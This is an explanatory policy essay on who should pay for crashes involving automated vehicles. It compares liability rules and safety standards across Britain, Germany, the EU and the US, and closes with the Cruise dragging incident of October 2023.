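Under **product liability**, the manufacturer pays, but the pedestrian has to prove that a defect caused the injuries. In an article from the University of Southern California's Gould School of Law, the law professor Gregory Keating says claimants must show that a better, feasible design existed. The British test, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is whether the product is as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. Under either test, the pedestrian needs experts who can work out from the logs what the software did, and the company usually holds the logs.

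Claimants face further obstacles under British law. The 1987 Act covers "goods or electricity", which may not include software sent over the air. The defect must have existed when the company supplied the product, so a defect introduced by a later update might not count. The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

Suppose the experts cost $100,000 and the pedestrian has an even chance of winning. Suing is worthwhile only if

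0.5 × value of the claim > $100,000

so the claim has to be worth more than $200,000. A pedestrian with serious injuries might have a claim that large, but one with a broken wrist probably wouldn't. Morgan notes that most motor claims are small.

A case can also take years. In August 2025, an American jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash that killed one pedestrian and injured another, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks*. The car was using Autopilot, which a driver has to supervise, so the jury also had to consider the driver's responsibility. A trial like this can teach a company a great deal about its software, but few crashes go to trial.

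Under **strict liability of the maker or operator**, the pedestrian only has to show that the taxi caused the injuries, and the company pays whatever the reason for the late braking. The two sides can still argue about the size of the loss and whether the pedestrian was careless, but this should take much less time than a dispute about software. The company has a financial reason to investigate every crash, though the rule doesn't require it to publish what it finds.

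Waymo both develops its driving system and runs a taxi service. When different companies do these jobs, a rule that makes only the operator pay for a crash may leave the developer, which can fix the software, paying nothing. The operator would need a contract that lets it recover the money from the developer.

**An insurer that pays first.** The taxi's insurer pays the pedestrian, who has to prove no more than under strict liability, and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The pedestrian doesn't have to wait for that second dispute. Insurers also have lawyers, experts and records of similar crashes, which most victims lack, and they can bring a test case that would cost more than the claim is worth. The company would learn from these lawsuits and from its premiums.

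But the insurer has to use the same product liability law under which the pedestrian would have lost, so Morgan expects that the insurer will often bear the loss. A manufacturer that doesn't buy the insurance itself may then feel little pressure to make its cars safer, except that unsafe cars cost more to insure.

Under a no-fault scheme, a public or industry fund pays anyone injured in a crash with an automated vehicle. Victims have to prove only their injury and the vehicle's involvement. New Zealand has a scheme like this for all kinds of accidents, and in return largely bars victims from suing for compensation. A fund could pay within weeks, even if the operator has gone bankrupt.

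If every company pays the fund the same levy per mile, careless companies pay no more per mile than careful ones, so the levy gives them no financial reason to improve. The fund could charge by injury record instead, but a small fleet's record depends heavily on chance. A fleet that drove five million miles at Waymo's injury rate would average about three injury crashes, but could easily have one or six.

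### Judging the software as a driver

Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed another way to decide these cases. Their model statute, set out in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024), would create a legal fiction called the "computer driver". A court would ask whether the software took at least as much care as an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have in similar circumstances. If it didn't, the computer driver would be negligent and the manufacturer would pay.

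Koopman (2023) stresses in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that an automated vehicle is compared with a reasonable driver rather than an average one. A fleet that drives better than the average driver can therefore still be negligent in a particular crash, and its good record is no defence.

In the invented crash, the pedestrian would use camera footage to show when the taxi braked, and argue that a careful driver would have slowed down in the rain and stopped in time. They wouldn't have to explain what went wrong inside the machine, such as whether a sensor or an update was to blame, as they would in a defect claim. Koopman would keep product liability in its usual role, but not as the only remedy for everyday crashes.

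The table shows whether the pedestrian would probably receive compensation, depending on why the taxi braked late. In the first two cases, an attentive human driver would have stopped in time.

| Rule | Company knew the sensor was weak in rain | Update had a fault that no test could have found | No driver could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence of a human user | No | No | No |
| Product liability | Probably | Doubtful | No |
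| Computer driver's duty of care | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strict liability, insurer first or no-fault fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The proposal also covers cars that share the driving with a person. It divides driving into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets rules for when responsibility passes from the machine to the human. For a set period after a car signals its user to take over, the user could not legally be found at fault, which directly addresses the moral crumple zone. Burke Robertson (2024) similarly recommends that courts treat the human and the machine as one system when they allocate liability.

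A weakness of the proposal is that machines can sometimes do better than any human. A taxi with sensors on every side might detect a pedestrian whom no driver could have seen. If the manufacturer had left out a cheap feature that would have prevented the crash, it would still escape liability under the comparison with a human driver, and the pedestrian would again have to prove a defect. The standard also requires someone to imagine what a careful driver would have done, and judges seem to be harsher on machines when they do this.

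Keating suspects that courts may reach this result anyway, by treating the vehicle like a human driver and adding product liability. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, prefer a statute. American states regulate drivers while the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, and software that drives could count as either. Classifying it as a driver would keep liability law with the states.

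### How liability affects spending on safety

Suppose that a taxi company has a 0.4 chance each year of a crash that causes a $2 million loss. Better wet-weather testing would cost $300,000 a year and cut that chance to 0.2. The expected saving is

(0.4 − 0.2) × $2,000,000 = $400,000

A company that bears the full loss will pay for the testing, because it comes out $100,000 ahead. A company that bears only half the loss saves $200,000 and won't, even though the testing is still worth more than it costs. In general, a company will take a precaution if

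s × (p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where s is the share of the loss that it bears, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the loss without and with the precaution, L is the loss, and c is the cost of the precaution. In this example, s has to be above 0.75. It can easily be lower if victims can't prove a defect, can't afford to sue, or settle for too little.

Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing. If courts always judged it careless to skip the tests, a company that skipped them would expect to pay 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000 a year, while a company that did them would pay only their $300,000 cost. A company would choose to test even if only half of victims won their cases. So negligence can give a stronger incentive than strict liability, but only for precautions that a court can recognise. It also leaves a careful company's victims with $400,000 a year in expected losses.

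Strict liability gives a company a reason to take even precautions that outsiders don't know about, and makes it pay more when its vehicles drive more miles. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser review economic models of these effects in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, including the economist Steven Shavell's proposal for a world with only autonomous vehicles. Owners would be strictly liable for every accident involving their vehicle, but would pay the state instead of the victim, who would need another source of compensation. In Shavell's model, this gives owners the right incentives for both how safely and how much their vehicles drive. Di and colleagues call the rule somewhat unrealistic.

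Liability also can't correct dangerous driving that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The Austin school district recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses at least 25 times in the 2025–26 school year. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, reports that the violations continued after Waymo updated its software in December 2025. Cities also need permits and penalties, partly so that they can act before anyone is hurt.

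### Whether liability could keep a safer machine off the road

Heavy liability could discourage companies from offering a machine that would save lives. Suppose that human drivers in a city cause $10 million of harm a year, and that victims can prove fault for 60% of it. The drivers and their insurers pay $6 million. If a company replaced them with an automated fleet that caused $7 million of harm, strict liability would make it pay the full $7 million. The company would prevent $3 million of harm but pay $1 million more than the drivers and their insurers did, so it might decide not to operate there.

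Morgan makes this objection to British law, arguing that liability should not favour one of two equally dangerous technologies. In the example, strict liability puts a machine at a disadvantage only if it reduces harm by less than 40%. If the 82% reduction in Waymo's injury crashes also applied to their cost, Waymo would pay $1.8 million, much less than the human drivers. The objection is therefore strongest for machines that are only slightly safer than people.

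One reply is to make human drivers strictly liable too, which Morgan thinks is worth considering. Another is the computer driver standard, under which the same kinds of mistake lead to liability whether a person or a machine is driving. Either would remove the disadvantage, but only strict liability for everyone would also compensate the victims of crashes that nobody could have avoided.

The cost may also be small compared with what the companies save. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the average claim of $300,000 assumed earlier, paying for every injury crash would cost about 20 cents a mile. Di and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that removing the driver saves a taxi service about $1.80 a mile. This comparison is rough because the claim figure is invented and the savings estimate is old, but a cost of that size seems unlikely to keep a good service off the road.

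Companies may fear rare, enormous verdicts more than steady compensation payments. In the Tesla case, $200 million of the $243 million award was punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than cover a victim's loss. Punitive damages can make up for the compensation a company avoids because many victims never sue, but they are hard to predict and insure against. A law could shield companies from punitive damages if they promptly pay every ordinary claim.

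Some writers would go further and limit ordinary liability. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, cites a proposal to limit it for manufacturers that take reasonable measures to control risk. This could work if regulators know which measures matter. But if the limit means a company pays only half of its losses, it has no financial reason to pay for the wet-weather testing unless the regulator has thought to require it. A government that wants the cars sooner could subsidise them instead, which would keep the incentive to be careful. The review also reports Koopman's view that clear duties for manufacturers could help the cars spread, because buyers would know when the manufacturer is responsible.

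### Which rule people would find fair

No experiment has compared public reactions to all five rules, so any ranking is partly a guess. Blaming the human user would probably be the least popular. People in several countries prefer rules that make manufacturers responsible, and prospective buyers dislike having to pay for a machine's mistakes. Product liability puts the cost on the right party in principle, but victims may find it unfair if they need a team of experts to win.

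Strict liability fits the common view that a company should pay for the dangers it profits from. It will seem harsh when a pedestrian runs out in front of a car that was driving correctly, though reducing the award for the pedestrian's carelessness would make it much less so. A no-fault fund is generous to victims, but it holds nobody responsible for the crash, and careful companies may resent paying for crashes caused by careless ones.

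The best combination seems to be an insurer that pays first and strict liability for the company that controls the software. The pedestrian gets paid without a long dispute, and the insurer can recover the money from the company without proving a defect. Where legislators won't accept strict liability, the computer driver standard is the best substitute because it removes most of the technical proof.

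### The law in December 2026

In Britain, the insurer pays first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since April 2021, makes the insurer liable. The insurer can't use its policy terms to avoid this liability, except in cases of forbidden software changes or missed safety updates. Other people remain liable too, and section 5 lets the insurer recover money from them.

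If the invented crash happened in London, the pedestrian would only have to show that the taxi caused the injuries while driving itself. A pedestrian who had been careless would be paid less. Morgan explains that to decide how much less, a court apparently has to imagine that the taxi was an ordinary car or a defective product. This could bring back the comparison with human drivers that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

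The Act applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and a vehicle isn't "driving itself" if a person needs to monitor it. The supervised taxis that Uber and Wayve run in London therefore seem to fall outside the rule, so a pedestrian hit by one would have to bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defect. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an authorisation process to replace the government's list.

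In **Germany**, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable for injuries that the vehicle's operation causes, except in cases of force majeure. The keeper is roughly the person or company that runs the vehicle at their own expense. Section 18 presumes that a human driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. A victim can also sue the manufacturer over a defect. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, the law firm Dentons considers this three-part model of manufacturer, owner and driver liability balanced.

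In the invented crash, the taxi company would pay as the car's keeper, and its compulsory insurance would cover the claim. The Act limits the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, or €10 million when an automated system was driving. Keepers of ordinary cars face the same rule with the lower limit, so Morgan's objection about favouring one technology largely does not apply to German law.

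**The European Union's** revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make defects easier to prove. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so for years the law that applies to a crash may depend on when the taxi entered the market or service.

The new directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that come from updates under their control. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules would help the pedestrian if a recent update had caused the late braking. Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the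 defect at the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it in early 2025, as Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel* reports, so each country's own law still governs negligence claims. Britain, which has left the Union, still has its 1987 Act.

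**The United States** has no federal law on who pays for these crashes. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that a House subcommittee approved in 2026, would require companies to submit detailed safety cases but would not create new liability rules, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. The states have gone in different directions:

- In Michigan, a manufacturer that runs a fleet under one state programme must assume liability whenever the driving system is at fault, under a 2016 law from the Michigan Legislature. The state's no-fault insurance law still applies, so an injured person can often claim basic costs without proving fault.
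- In Tennessee, the engaged system counts as the driver when a court decides whether the vehicle's owner is liable. This applies only if the system was operated reasonably and according to the manufacturer's instructions, according to PocketLaw's *Liability for Accidents Involving an Ads-Operated Vehicle*. It protects careful owners, but leaves victims to ordinary product liability and negligence law.
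- In Texas, the engaged system is itself the operator under a law described in an analysis from the Texas Legislature. A handout from the state's motor vehicle department, TxDMV, instead calls the operator whoever causes the system to engage. The difference matters because software has no money to pay a victim.

Insurance requirements vary just as much. IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) shows that California, Nevada and New Mexico require at least $5 million of liability cover, while Georgia and Texas require only the cover an ordinary vehicle needs. As of July, 14 states had no specific rules for testing or deploying these vehicles. Cline's *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns* (2026) reports that Virginia, which allows only a small pilot programme for roadwork vehicles, has a working group drafting wider rules that will cover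 liability.

### How companies can still avoid paying

A company can use a contract to push the blame onto users. *Changing Lanes* accuses Tesla of pushing liability "outward at every layer it can", and contrasts this with Waymo's prompt and open crash reports. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), a statement to Congress, describes a carmaker that told customers they would be able to play video games on the dashboard but would not commit to taking responsibility if the car crashed while they played.

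These terms don't bind a pedestrian who never agreed to them, but they can help a company argue that the user was at fault. After Tesla won one Autopilot case, the injured driver's lawyer told the Daily Journal that the jury had blamed the driver for choosing to turn the system on. Legislators can make such terms unenforceable against victims, as Britain has done for insurance policies. Burke Robertson also recommends that customers sue for fraud or breach of warranty when manufacturers exaggerate what a car can do. Customers could bring these claims before anyone gets hurt, to recover the money they lost.

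Under almost any liability rule, a victim with a good claim can lose because data is missing. If a private car can drive itself for part of a trip, the victim may need its records to show whether the human or the system was driving. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that the British Act has no rules on recording or sharing this data, whereas Germany requires a device to record it. Texas requires commercial operators to fit a recorder but exempts personal vehicles, where doubt about who was driving is most likely. The simplest remedy is to presume that missing records would have supported the victim if the company had a duty to keep them.

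Even complete records may stay secret. Koopman warned Congress that private arbitration on a company's terms lowers the expected cost of each injury and keeps defects from public discussion. Arbitration clauses mostly affect customers, but a pedestrian can also agree to keep quiet in a settlement. If publicity about a braking fault would cost the company $1 million in further claims, the company could offer the pedestrian an extra $200,000 for silence, and both would gain at the other victims' expense. A law can let the parties keep the amount private and still require the company to report the cause of the crash to the regulator.

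Finally, the company may not have enough money to pay the judgment. A firm with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that. In the earlier example, it would bear only half of the $2 million loss, so it would skip the wet-weather testing even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance pays the victim and can restore the incentive to test if the insurer charges less for safer practices.

Insurance may fail when many cars share the same fault. If one bad update caused ten $2 million crashes, the claims would come to $20 million, four times the limit of a $5 million fleet-wide policy. Keating notes that insurers are pulling back from AI-related cover because they fear such linked losses.

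Britain has a gap for uninsured vehicles as well. Morgan describes the 2018 Act as making the owner of an uninsured automated vehicle strictly liable, but section 2 makes an uninsured owner liable only if it is a public body or the Crown, which don't have to insure. The insurance industry's fund for victims of uninsured drivers had no agreement to cover automated vehicles when Morgan wrote. A pedestrian hit by a private automated car whose owner had illegally let the insurance lapse could therefore have only a product liability claim, which the Act was meant to spare them. A guarantee fund that all operators pay into would close this gap, and could also pay victims when a company's insurance runs out.

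## Setting the safety standard and enforcing it

Liability rules take effect after a crash. The official who issues the permit also has to decide how safe a fleet must be before it carries anyone, and how to tell when it is no longer safe enough.

The usual starting point is a positive risk balance, the condition that a machine causes less total harm than the human activity it replaces. Germany's ethics commission held in 2017 that officials could not justify licensing automated vehicles without one, and German carmakers have since treated it as their main test of acceptable safety. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that it is necessary but think it is insufficient on its own, because it is hard to measure fairly and because a fleet could achieve it in ways most people would find intolerable.

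### What a lower total can hide

The danger of human driving depends heavily on the road. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Suppose a region's drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on safe roads and five on dangerous ones, and drive the same distance on each, so their average is three. An automated fleet that drives only on the safe roads and has 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would have half the average human rate, but its rate would be 50% higher than that of human drivers on the same roads.

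New equipment can also make software look better than it is. Suppose people in older cars have 100 crashes, people in newer cars with automatic emergency braking would have 80, and software driving those newer cars has 90. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes, although its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of a supervised driving feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, though fewer than American cars in general.

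Even an accurate total of deaths may not show whether a fleet is safe enough. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. The case is extreme, but it is less far-fetched now that Waymo cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. To address such cases, Koopman and Widen add five requirements.

A fleet should not transfer risk to vulnerable people, who for Koopman and Widen include pedestrians, cyclists, road workers, disabled people, children and people with darker skin. Today's road users can also bear added risk if a company exposes them to immature software so that later road users will be safer. For emergencies, Koopman and Widen suggest a simple rule that once a car predicts it will hurt somebody, it may act to reduce the harm but may not steer into anyone who wasn't already in danger.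 The rule would sometimes lead to more deaths, for example when a full car hits a tree instead of one pedestrian, but engineers can define it and build it now, while the philosophical argument continues.

The software should almost never drive negligently, and a good fleet average doesn't excuse negligence here, just as it doesn't in a claim for compensation. Koopman and Widen also want companies to count crashes for which someone else was mostly to blame. A fleet that brakes for no visible reason might have twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers without ever being legally at fault. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to an analysis cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators.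 A fleet should therefore cause fewer crashes than human drivers and also be in fewer crashes overall.

Companies should follow the safety standards their own industry wrote. These mostly require a company to look for hazards and deal with them, and leave the choice of technology open. Companies often object that standards stifle innovation. Koopman and Widen point out that the creator of the Titan, the small submarine that imploded in 2023, had said much the same. One disaster doesn't show that standards would have prevented it, but the comparison does show why a regulator should ask which standard is the obstacle, and why, before accepting the innovation argument.

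Regulators should also judge each dangerous behaviour separately. American and European rules prohibit unreasonable risk, while British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, officials applying either test ask whether the company could have fixed a particular hazard at a sensible cost. Tesla therefore had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs, regardless of their overall crash rate.

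The last requirement covers ethics and equity, including where companies test, what they may keep secret and whom they let take the blame. Koopman and Widen object to testing prototypes in poor districts, where injured residents would probably receive less compensation. They also cite the fatal Uber crash in 2018. Federal investigators found that the company's poor safety culture had created the conditions for the crash. The test driver pleaded guilty and received supervised probation, while the company settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge.

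### What extra tests cost

Each of these requirements gives an official another reason to refuse approval. Someone who wants fast approval can object that this sacrifices a sure benefit to complete a checklist, and that insisting on a perfect design delays a good one. In the region where Design A would eventually save 30 lives a year, a requirement that delayed it by six months would lead to 15 more deaths.

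A safety check may still be worth the delay. Suppose a six-month check leads to 15 deaths by delaying a system, and the system has a fault that would kill two people a year and go unnoticed for ten years. A check that reliably found the fault would prevent 20 deaths, a net saving of five lives. But a check with only an even chance of finding it would prevent ten deaths on average, fewer than the delay causes. Officials should therefore ask how long each test takes and what it is likely to find. Few of them publish this information.

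Most of what Koopman and Widen want need not take six months. A company can follow industry standards while it develops the car, and regulators can watch for risk transfer and negligent driving once a small fleet is running. Proving that the fleet causes fewer deaths would take longer, but they don't ask for that before launch. They argue that nobody can prove it so early. This also undermines the case for fast approval, because an official can't approve a car based on a net benefit that no one has measured.

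They wrote when robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo has now driven 271 million and can show a large fall in injuries, so the harm from delaying its cars is much less speculative, but a company without such a record can't use Waymo's to argue against delay.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, covers much of this, but not all the rules needed to use it are in place yet. A vehicle first needs technical approval, and then the Secretary of State for Transport must authorise it as able to drive itself safely and legally. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as it is in use. When nobody in the vehicle could take over, a licensed operator is also responsible for problems on the journey.

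Under the Act, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. They still have ordinary duties such as keeping the car insured, and they become responsible for the driving again if they take over or ignore a proper request to do so. This removes much of the moral crumple zone from criminal law, as long as the request comes early enough for a person to respond.

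Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, without deciding who was to blame. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, and a more serious one if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, and it bans companies from misleading drivers into thinking that a car they must supervise can drive itself.

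A Statement of Safety Principles determines how safe the cars must be. The government published a draft in June 2026. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. The draft adopts "careful and competent human drivers" as the standard.

This is stricter than the average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people do a fifth of the driving and crash four times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then

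0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

times that of careful drivers, so a fleet that only matched the average would be 60% more dangerous than a careful person.

In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they doubted that the cars could reach it. Research by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. In six government workshops, people moderately supported the proposed standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was above average.

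The British government's consultation gives two main reasons for not setting a standard higher than "careful and competent". The first is that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, and the second is that a standard stricter than the new United Nations rules for automated driving would probably delay the cars and their safety benefits. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody has precisely defined "careful and competent" either. The Dutch vehicle authority comes closer to a precise definition by asking for the skill of someone who could enter training as a driving examiner. The second reason is the delay argument again, with no estimate of how long the delay would be.

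The draft contains ten principles, most of which describe good driving: obey traffic law, stay in control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, and behave predictably. The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. It assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will also produce better results. This is plausible, but a car can pass a driving test and still fail in situations that no examiner would think to include. The Act requires an annual report on how the cars perform, which should eventually show whether the assumption holds.

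The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supports the draft as a foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Industries rarely ask for more detail in their own regulation, but a vague standard makes it hard for a company to know when it has done enough.

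### Whether the British draft protects every group

The heading of the sixth principle, which concerns fairness between groups, is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all". The explanation beneath it is weaker and refers only to avoiding a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Design A, which cuts total deaths but raises deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by a third, would not meet the standard in the heading. It might meet the one in the explanation if an official thought the increase was proportionate to the lives saved. The government probably intends the stricter reading, since it states elsewhere in the consultation that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The final text should make that clear and name the groups in advance.

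A harder problem is testing whether an automated car transfers risk from one type of road user to another. An examiner can see whether a car gives one cyclist enough room, but a small, constant drift towards the kerb, whose harm to cyclists adds up over millions of miles, can be detected only in fleet data. The tenth principle helps a little, because it requires cars to be compared with sober, attentive and law-abiding human drivers in similar places. But officials who apply a principle mainly before authorisation can't catch a transfer of risk that becomes visible afterwards, unless the annual report breaks down injuries by type of road user.

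### American oversight and the Cybercab

The United States has no equivalent of British authorisation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, writes standards for vehicle equipment, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. Officials can check afterwards and order a recall if they find a dangerous defect. The standards cover things like brakes, mirrors and seat belts, but none yet sets out how well software has to drive.

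NHTSA relies on crash reports to spot bad driving. In 2025 it shortened the reporting rules, dropping duplicate reports and some types of crash that it had seldom needed to follow up. From June to December that year, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving systems that a driver must supervise. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

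A company whose vehicle can't meet an equipment standard can apply for an exemption, usually by showing that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The agency must invite public comment before it decides. Under a process introduced in 2025, it can grant an exemption with narrow operating conditions, then loosen or tighten them as the software changes. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but the notice mentions public comment only on the application, not on later changes to the conditions, which could matter just as much to people on the street.

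In March 2026, NHTSA began work on standards for how automated vehicles drive. According to an agenda item quoted by the law firm Sidley, the standards would list driving skills, each with a test that is "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Federal law requires objective tests because companies certify their own vehicles and need to know what counts as a pass. A British official can ask whether a car is considerate around pedestrians, but a company certifying its own cars could pass almost anything under that wording. The American standards will take longer to write and will probably leave out whatever engineers can't easily measure.

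In June 2026 the United States also voted for the UN rules. They require companies to have a safety management system, monitor their cars in use, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

Tesla's Cybercab shows how much self-certification leaves to the company. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had petitioned NHTSA about its own unconventional vehicle and won approval in July. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab already met every standard that applied to it. NHTSA opened an inquiry the day the rides began, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. One of the questions in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab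 FMVSS Certification* (2026) is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply.

The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. NHTSA proposed in June to rewrite it for driverless cars, but the existing version stays in force until the rewrite is finished, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) notes. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Tesla replied at the end of October, and the public version of its answer is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential, according to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026).

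None of this shows that the Cybercab is dangerous. NHTSA has the full answer, and Tesla may have a good legal argument, but residents of Austin have no way to check whether it is sound. The inquiry also concerns equipment, so its outcome won't show how well the car drives. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a separate petition, supported by three videos, which complains that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. No crashes are on file, and in October the agency was still deciding whether to investigate.

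### How California cites a car with no driver

States decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads, and California has the most detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, while the California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. Until 2026, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no formal power to take milder action. It had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it can restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or hours, or keep it off the road in bad weather.

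Companies must also test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then another 50,000 without one, before they can deploy an ordinary-sized vehicle. The mileage alone shows little about safety. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 3.77 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000, so a fleet with the same rate would have about an 83% chance of completing a phase without an injury crash. The rules also require a safety case, and officials will have to rely mostly on that to judge whether the car is safe.

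Police can send a company a notice when its autonomous car breaks a traffic law. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* gives the start date as July 2026. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fixed penalty. Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that counting violations might be enough if something happens as a result. But police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the count depends on companies reporting their own violations. Having police send a copy directly to the DMV would cost almost nothing.

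The rules for emergencies are more demanding. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that local officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. Companies must also report every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human to move it. The DMV used to learn about these stoppages from social media and the news.

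### Cruise, October 2023

California wrote many of these rules after Cruise collapsed. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let the company run its paid service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews, stopped at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software had correctly tracked her before the collision but then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

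The company's first public statement blamed the Nissan, and its staff showed journalists a video that ended just before the Cruise car hit her. They didn't yet know about the dragging. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew, but Cruise never corrected its public statement. That day it briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and other agencies. Staff meant to play the full 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The police, the fire department and the city's transport agency did see the whole video and discussed the dragging with the company. NHTSA received a copy within hours.

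The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, recalled its software and lost its chief executive. Nine more senior people left in December.

Most of this account comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. But they didn't interview the regulators, and couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't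 cover those at General Motors.

In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. By the end of the year, General Motors had announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that the service would not return.

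### How much of the damage was the injury

Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's suspension a self-inflicted wound, and the regulators' actions support that view. Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash and lost them after the DMV concluded that it had withheld information. The three financial penalties, totaling about $2.1 million, were also for what Cruise told officials rather than for the crash itself. Waymo's cars have since injured people, including a child, and Waymo has kept its permits.

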